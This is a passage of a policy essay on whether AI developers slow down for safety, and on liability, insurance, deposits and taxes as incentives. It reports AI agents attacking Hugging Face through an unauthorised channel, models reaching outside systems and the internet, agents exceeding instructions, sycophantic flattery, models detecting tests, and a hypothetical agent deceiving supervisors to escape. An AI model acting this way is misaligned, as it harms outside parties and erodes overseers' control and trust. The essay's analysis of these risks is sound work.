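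Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can copy, and its reputation helps it recruit. When a candidate joins because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is judging his own strategy, but the claim is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce.

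If the theory is right, building AI could be in Amodei's interest even without the money. Suppose the chance of a fatal disaster is 25% without Anthropic and 24% with it. He lowers his own risk of death by running the company. But he concedes that a leading company speeds up the field. If that raised the chance to 26%, he would be endangering himself, and nobody can measure such a small difference.

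Amodei says that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if he is wrong, or to stop if he does notice. According to Axios, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said in September that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic evidently doesn't treat this as a reason to stop now, which makes the promise weaker than it sounds.

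Amodei's other reasons are AI's benefits and the fear that authoritarian states will build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago.

Elon Musk, who has put the risk of extinction from AI as high as 20%, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. At the launch of a new model in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. To someone who feels this way, seeing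 superintelligence arrive may be worth some risk of death.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

### What the companies stopped

A company can act quickly when a fault is obvious, as a mild case from 2025 shows. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them absurdly, praised bad ideas, and encouraged their anger and doubts. This could be dangerous for someone in mental distress. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within about four days. It later said the update had done well in its usual tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

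Market pressure worked well here because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, could see the problem for themselves, and knew which company was responsible. Withdrawing the update was also easy, because OpenAI still had the previous version. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, but it had not been especially careful beforehand, since it had released the update despite its testers' doubts.

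The companies' decisions in 2026 involved more expensive work. Several were about reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a system learns to produce higher-scoring results.

| Company and month | Trigger | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
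| Anthropic, August | Its models had reached real outside systems during tests | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | Poor results in internal safety tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
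| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

About 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel before and during the July attack, according to *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026). OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted because of concerns about security and alignment.

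The attack did too little direct damage to explain the pause. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI had more to fear from losing customers' trust, from regulators, and from what the attack suggested about its next models.

Anthropic searched its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents and disclosed three runs in which its models had reached real systems outside the test, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and froze some of its training environments.

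Anthropic might have been able to keep those incidents quiet, so its disclosure is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's response to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. But by then investigators and journalists were searching for more cases, and Anthropic would have looked much worse if someone else had found the incidents.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet. Qianlong reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company permanently ended that training run and announced the wider pause on 25 September.

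News reports disagree about why OpenAI paused training. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on American government websites. OpenAI had disclosed its investigation of them only hours before announcing the pause. OpenAI blames the agent that reached the internet. The dates support OpenAI's account, since by its count the pause began 11 days before 1 October, on 20 September. The government incidents may still have affected how long OpenAI waited and how much it told the public.

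During an 11-day pause in frontier model training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. The pause therefore produced useful safety work.

It is harder to tell whether the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

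The pause also didn't interrupt OpenAI's sales, because ChatGPT and the models it sells to other businesses kept running. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion from July to September, so 11 days of sales are worth about $1.2 billion. The pause left computing power idle and caused some delay to future models. Altman and Brockman say it put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, but they don't give a figure.

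Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, since a new model brings in customers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the October release after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. That is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, because a business that asks an agent to update its accounts doesn't want it to change other files. OpenAI could therefore have shelved the model partly because a version that followed instructions would sell better.

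### A delay without an accident

The best evidence that a company will hold back because of harm it only predicts is Anthropic's November delay of pretraining, the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. He says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company will extend it if progress by January isn't good enough.

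Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were in the process of joining them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These engineers could have been working on the next product, so the company gave up product work as well as six weeks of time.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept working, the delay would halve that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, according to UA.News, and OpenAI had also lost some time in August and September.

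The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October IPO filing, among the risks to investors. The filing makes the delay more credible, since a false statement there could have legal consequences, and the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

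According to the filing, Anthropic also wanted to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, which suggests a selfish motive. Anyone who stole them could run a model that Anthropic had spent a fortune developing, so even a company that cared nothing about humanity might delay training until it could protect its property. Wanting better alignment is less obviously selfish, though customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

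Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches notes that some index funds had to buy the shares that day, and investors had already had a month to read about the delay in the filing.

### How much slower did development become?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

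The exception makes sense for a developer that expects its rivals to continue whatever it does. But companies are under the most pressure to cut corners in a close race, when none has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same exception, they could all keep building with safeguards they considered inadequate because the others were still building. Anthropic's November delay shows that it can still pause without a firm pledge, but it can also decide for itself when to resume.

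The companies released new models soon after the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

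The companies didn't necessarily break their promises. They could have finished training these models before the pauses, and Amodei had said that pacing the frontier doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. But the companies stopped work on future products much more readily than they stopped selling current ones.

However, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. The company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing some new ones to the general public, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Holding back Mythos may have hurt the company's business the most, although it attracted much less attention than the November delay.

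UNN also reports that a METR study found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI exactly doubled the pace and a company stopped development completely for six weeks each year, it would make 92 weeks' worth of progress at its old speed in the other 46 weeks. Over the year, it would still advance 77% faster than without AI's help. A pause of a few weeks can allow time for particular repairs, but it doesn't return development to its old speed.

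Anthropic is trying another way to slow this feedback. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

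The difference between a 14-day and a 60-day wait matters because Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart. If it finished training models at the same interval, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of such research for less than a third of the time. Under a 60-day wait, a newer model would arrive before the company could use the last one. UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and rivals, which is plausible, though Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability work.

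A company can also make its models more capable without releasing them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable than any on the market and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Withholding these models prevents customers from misusing them but, as Anthropic acknowledges, doesn't remove the danger, because the company may still use them itself. Rivals also can't see how capable these models are, which makes it harder for them to match each other's restraint.

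### Asking for limits on everyone

Employees of AI companies asked for collective limits in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the phrase for his own essay on 12 September, which was a significant change from his position in January. He had argued then that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable, because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies slowed down.

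He said he had changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

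The first step of his plan was to have outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, so that others could check its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law might otherwise prevent them from coordinating. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

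The other steps require rivals to take part, which Amodei presents as a benefit. He writes that if everyone slowed down together, companies could gain time for safety without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. A self-interested company in Gan's model would want the same thing.

Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and also promised to accept embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company may act without a common rule, but not that it would delay for long if its rivals didn't.

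The US government was less willing to slow AI down. In September, Donald Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails, saying that the only guardrail needed was a strong, smart president. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, though he also signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies and agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. AI companies had little reason to expect that the government would soon restrain their rivals.

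Amodei's second essay therefore asks Congress for a law that would require companies to assess risks and accept independent testing, and would let the government block a model it judged too dangerous. Altman and Brockman also want shared standards. They say they don't know whether competitors hold themselves to standards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can't tell how careful Anthropic is, it can't safely match Anthropic's caution, even if both companies would prefer to be careful.

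Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a shared limit under which developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they could monitor their models better. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample. Exame reports that the error score on part of OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't propose that range as the limit. The scores wouldn't reflect improvements that developers make after pretraining, and companies would have to test their models on the same text for the scores to be comparable.

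Mowshowitz writes that even under the more modest plan for embedded evaluators, companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. Those secrets are a large part of what makes a lead over competitors valuable, so companies with more secrets may have more to lose from being checked.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether Amodei should have so much influence over the pace of AI development. He agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A limit on every company's pace could help preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it isn't a reason to reject a slowdown.

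Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

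### Did they fear for their companies or for everyone?

Four of the five decisions to hold back in 2026 followed an incident or a failed test that a company could trace to its own models. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in 2025, but it didn't lead Anthropic to halt its work then. At first sight, visible harm to one company seems to deter companies much more than predicted harm to everyone.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling later models from the weak ones available then. A pause would indeed achieve little if nobody could use the time well, but this argument is less convincing for 2025, when AI companies were already selling agents.

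An accident can also change what someone believes about the risk of a larger disaster. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that her company's training methods produce agents willing to attack outsiders. She expects an attack during testing with 50% probability if they do and 2% if they don't. After an attack, she should raise her estimate from 10% to about 74%. She might then stop training because she fears extinction, even though the attack did little damage. The timing of the pauses therefore can't show whether executives were protecting their companies' reputations or everyone's lives.

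Investigations may explain some of the timing. A senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, and at the end of that month an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection and competition regulator, was investigating AI companies. OpenAI's August pause came before the senator's inquiry, but Axios reported that the regulator had started work before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A company under investigation has a reason to stop doing whatever attracted the investigators. This explains the pauses after incidents better than Anthropic's November delay, which affected a training run that nobody outside the company had seen.

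Anthropic's public offering gave it reasons both to be careful and to hurry. Another serious incident in October could have ruined the offering, but investors were also paying for rapid growth. Anthropic warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches. It evidently thought some buyers would see caution as a drawback. OpenAI was not publicly traded and still paused twice, though it too was looking for new investors.

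Some people saw the warnings as advertising, because calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful. Axios reports that critics interpreted Hubinger's statement about extinction as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before the IPO. Quartz said an earlier essay by Amodei, which called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", served partly to position his company. Publicity might explain an essay, but it is a poor explanation for saying publicly that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI would drop a release that could have brought in customers.

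Sincere concern fits more of the evidence, including Anthropic's disclosure of incidents that the victims had missed and its transfer of engineers away from more profitable work. It is also compatible with the other motives, since a chief executive can fear extinction, want to impress investors and worry about regulators at the same time. Each of these would lead her to pause after an accident.

The motives would conflict if caution became expensive enough. By Gan's illustrative figures, a company that delays alone loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff per month, so an 11-day pause would cost about 1% and a six-week delay about 4%. Those are large sums for companies worth more than $1 trillion, but far less than dropping out of the race would cost. Exame reports that employees at both companies were discussing in November whether to stop training even more advanced models. Neither company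 had announced that it would stop.

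## Do liability, insurance and investors make developers pay for the risks they create?

By Gan's figures, a six-week delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by about 4%. A self-interested developer won't accept that loss to protect strangers unless harming them would also cost it money. Liability law can do this by making the developer pay for victims' losses. A company that expects a court to order it to pay $200 million for an accident has a reason to prevent one. This works only if the victims can prove their case and the company can afford to pay.

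### Harm larger than the company

A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argues that people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause will do dangerous things too often and with too little care. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

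Even the largest AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning that they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion. It would not spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although that would save other people $90 billion on average.

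| Harm, if it happens | Expected harm at a 1% risk | Most that a $1 trillion company can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Human extinction | About $800 trillion, at $10 million a life | Nothing, because nobody could sue |

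The victims would probably get less than the table suggests. About three-quarters of Anthropic's value at its IPO depended on future growth, and that value would vanish after a disaster. Its shareholders would still lose everything, so the deterrent would be the same, but the victims would have to share what was left with the company's suppliers. A small start-up has even less to lose. A large developer might also put its riskiest work into a separate company with few assets, if the courts let it.

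Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a $6 billion precaution would halve the trillion-dollar company's risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company only $5 billion in expected damages, so it wouldn't take it. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would free the company from liability and save it $10 billion.

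But to apply a negligence rule, a court must know what proper care is. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. A careful developer would also pay nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk, an expected harm of $50 billion, so it might go ahead with a project that earned far less than that.

### Could insurance cover the rest?

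If the trillion-dollar company bought insurance for the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion, so the company would pay for all the harm it could expect to cause. But $90 billion of that would cover damages it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy, so it has little reason to buy the policy. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about average profits buys no insurance.

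Governments could make insurance compulsory. A company that had to pay a $100 billion premium would drop a project on which it expected to earn $50 billion. Shavell (2005) examines compulsory insurance, along with a rule that anyone doing something dangerous must own a minimum amount of assets.

Insurance can also make companies more careful if insurers can check their precautions and charge less to those that take them. If an insurer can't check, the policy weakens the company's reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for the accident. An insurer can find out fairly easily how a developer guards its computers against theft, but whether a model would behave well outside tests is much harder to find out. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to recognise that they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

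Insurers can be judgment-proof too. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital between them in 2025, so they couldn't have paid for a $10 trillion disaster.

Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to ordinary business policies that excludes harm from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.03% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking a year later. If exclusions leave a developer uninsured, no insurer has a reason to inspect its work, though the developer still has a reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for.

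### Larger damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of such a disaster before it happens. When a smaller accident reveals that risk, courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

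For example, suppose the trillion-dollar company's project also has a 30% chance of causing a $100 million accident. The company would not have to pay for $90 billion of the expected harm from a catastrophe. To offset this, a court could add $300 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, which would raise the company's expected payments by 30% of that, or $90 billion.

This use of punitive damages works only if small accidents are likely enough. If the smaller accident had a 5% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the company again could not pay. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it. If a court thought the chance was 0.01% instead of 1%, the damages would be at least 100 times smaller.

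Current American law doesn't allow anything like this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's forum summary of his argument, identifies two gaps: victims have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they would be 3,000 times.

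Developers might also respond by preventing only the accidents that get them sued. A company could stop its agents from causing visible trouble in tests without making them less dangerous once they were more capable. Weil accepts this objection in a comment on the post, and replies that damages should depend heavily on how much preventing that type of accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. An agent that deceived its supervisors to escape from a test would then cost its developer far more than a chatbot that gave someone the wrong dose of a medicine, even if both did the same damage. The rule is sensible, but to apply it a court would need to understand why the agent misbehaved, and even the developer may not know.

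Some scholars think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on others. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows more about its system than a regulator. By February 2026, his proposal combined punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

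### A deposit before deployment

In Tan's model of two rivals, fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't stop either from deploying, because each would suffer it whoever caused it. A penalty that only the first to deploy has to pay doesn't cancel out in this way. If the penalty is *L* and applies when the system proves unsafe, a rival races only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *s*) × *L*) ÷ *s*,

where *V* is the prize, *I* the investment and *s* the chance that the system is safe. With an investment of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe that would cost each rival 20, racing starts at a prize of 1.25 if there is no penalty. A penalty of 10 raises this to 3.75. A penalty of 40, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each rival, raises it to 11.25, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for both rivals together.

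Nobody could collect such a penalty after everyone had died, so Tan wants the developer to pay a deposit before deployment. An independent custodian would hold it and return it once the system had proved safe. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, even if nothing went wrong.

This forfeit is stricter than the penalty in Tan's formula, which applies only if the system is unsafe. Because the forfeit applies whether or not the system is safe, it can be smaller. In the example, a forfeit of 8 would be enough to raise the threshold to 11.25, because the two rivals together can expect to lose 8 from a deployment.

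Developers could not afford even the smaller sum for a real catastrophe. If a disaster would cost each of two rivals $10 trillion, the deposit in Tan's formula would be $20 trillion, more than 80 times the cash Anthropic had after its IPO. The certain version would still be $4 trillion. Tan concedes that nobody could post the full amount for global ruin, and that no legal system would exist after an existential disaster to collect anything beyond the deposit. He argues that a partial deposit would still help, because the same misalignment could cause both survivable and existential disasters, and a certificate would make both less likely.

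That depends on whether certifiers can detect dangerous systems. If they can't, a developer could pass, recover its deposit and deploy a dangerous system anyway. A developer that expected winning to bring it total dominance might forfeit the money, as Tan acknowledges. In a race between the United States and China, no authority could make either side pay a deposit.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize, which makes winning less important. With the same numbers, the loser would have to receive about 44% to raise the racing threshold to 11.25. If each rival would lose 200 in a catastrophe instead of 20, the loser's share would have to be about 49%. If the prize were split equally, neither rival would want to go first, because the follower would receive the same share without paying for the investment. That could delay even a safe system, though Tan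 considers delay much less serious than ruin.

Developers could share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this idea to the race in which one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. Without a clause, the stronger team cuts its safety to about 20% in order to win.

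Suppose both teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, but giving the whole prize to good causes is only 40% as bad. If both promise half the prize to good causes, the winner's safety rises to 32%. If both promise about 87%, the winner can be completely safe. The larger promise benefits both teams, raising the stronger team's expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.65 and the weaker team's from 0 to about 0.52, where keeping the whole prize for certain is worth 1.

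A developer might fear being the only one to sign, so the clause could be written to take effect only after every competitor has signed. Ensuring that the winner keeps its promise is harder, because a decisive technological lead might allow it to obstruct the courts. Shareholders may also object, since investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion did so largely because they expected it to keep its future profits.

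### Taxing AI

A government can collect a tax without waiting for an accident or proving who caused it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to make those who cause harm pay for it, to share the gains and costs more fairly, and to fund the government's oversight of AI. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit payments, and the US Congress can pass many tax measures with a simple majority.

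Most of the American proposals they describe would do little about catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in shares of large AI companies, to start a public investment fund. A company would owe no more for building a dangerous model than for building a safe one. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Electricity is easy to measure, but a company would pay the same tax whether it used the power to train a more dangerous model or to check that an existing one is safe.

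A tax that corrected for catastrophic risk would have to rise with the risk. In Tan's example, a tax of 8 on each deployment would work like the certain penalty. For the trillion-dollar company's project, the tax would be $100 billion at a 1% risk and $10 billion at 0.1%. Nobody can measure such risks accurately enough to choose between those figures. A government could instead tax the computing used to train the largest models, but this would tax careful and careless developers equally.

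Faivre and Cen warn that a tax could lead companies to move their computing to countries with lower taxes, place the cost on the wrong people, and hold back innovation. They recommend taxes as a supplement to other rules. Using the revenue to fund oversight may be their most practical suggestion, because even a badly targeted tax could pay for good inspectors.

### What the law costs developers now

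The clearest large payment so far has been for copyright. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement was about a third of its revenue for the year. The harm was easy to count, and it was clear who had caused it.

Cases about physical harm are more difficult. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and OpenAI denied responsibility. The family knew which product he had used, but they still had to show that it had caused his death. Someone who loses power in a cyberattack might not even know that the attackers used AI.

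Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their systems, even if the developers had been careful. The same year, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models. Her proposal might produce useful information, but it would make victims less likely to be compensated and give developers less reason to fear an accident.

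Fines can work before anyone is hurt, because regulators can impose them when a company breaks a safety rule. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its revenue rate from July to September 2026. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the same rate. The European fine is large enough to make it worth spending a few hundred million dollars to follow a rule, but neither fine is large enough to make it worth giving up a model expected to earn $10 billion.

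### Do investors punish dangerous developers?

The warnings about existential risk in Anthropic's IPO filing are only weak evidence that investors demanded caution, because disclosing a danger also makes it harder for shareholders to sue the company over it.

There is no clear evidence that incidents involving their own models reduced the value of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic raised a record sum months after disclosing that its models had reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI was still seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, after the public had learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By December it had lowered that figure by about 11%, but its revenue had stalled in the meantime, which is a simpler explanation. Both figures were also asking prices, which reflect what a company hopes investors will pay.

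Rational investors may mark down a developer's shares for a risk of bankruptcy, but hardly at all for a risk of human extinction. If they learned of an extra 1% chance that a disaster would make Anthropic's shares worthless, the company's value should fall by about 1%, or $15 billion. Many technology shares move by 1% on an ordinary day. If the disaster were extinction, the shares might not fall at all, because investors would have nothing safer to buy. An investor who sold her shares to buy farmland would lose the farmland too.

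Large investment funds have a better reason to care about disasters that people would survive. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money if one AI developer damaged the rest of the economy. If it owned 5% of Anthropic and 5% of every other company on the stock market, it would bear 5% of the damage to those companies, and might want Anthropic to be more cautious even if that lowered Anthropic's profits. But Anthropic's founders could outvote the fund, so it could do little more than object or sell its shares.

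### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering biological and chemical threats, among others, and keep them from hacking.
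2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no penalties. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In October he also set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report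 on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. A company still gains as much by arriving a month earlier, so in his model it still puts half its computing into capability research. Audits can reduce the danger only by making companies do more or better safety research. Gan estimates the effect of both, starting from his assumption that companies use 5% of their computing for safety.

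| Effect of the audits | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Companies spend 10% on safety | 59% | 68% |
| Companies spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |

In this model, companies race faster when safety improves. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at their old pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. If 25% of computing were used for safety, a shared rule on speed would lower the chance to about 4%.

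Gan probably overstates how much companies would speed up in the 25% case, because his model ignores customers. Spending 75% of computing on capability research and 25% on safety would leave none to serve them, and a company that earned $17 billion in three months wouldn't stop doing so. All the figures also start from a 75% chance of catastrophe, far above most researchers' estimates. His more basic point, that a company can pass every audit and still gain by being first, holds without these numbers.

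### The case for voluntary audits

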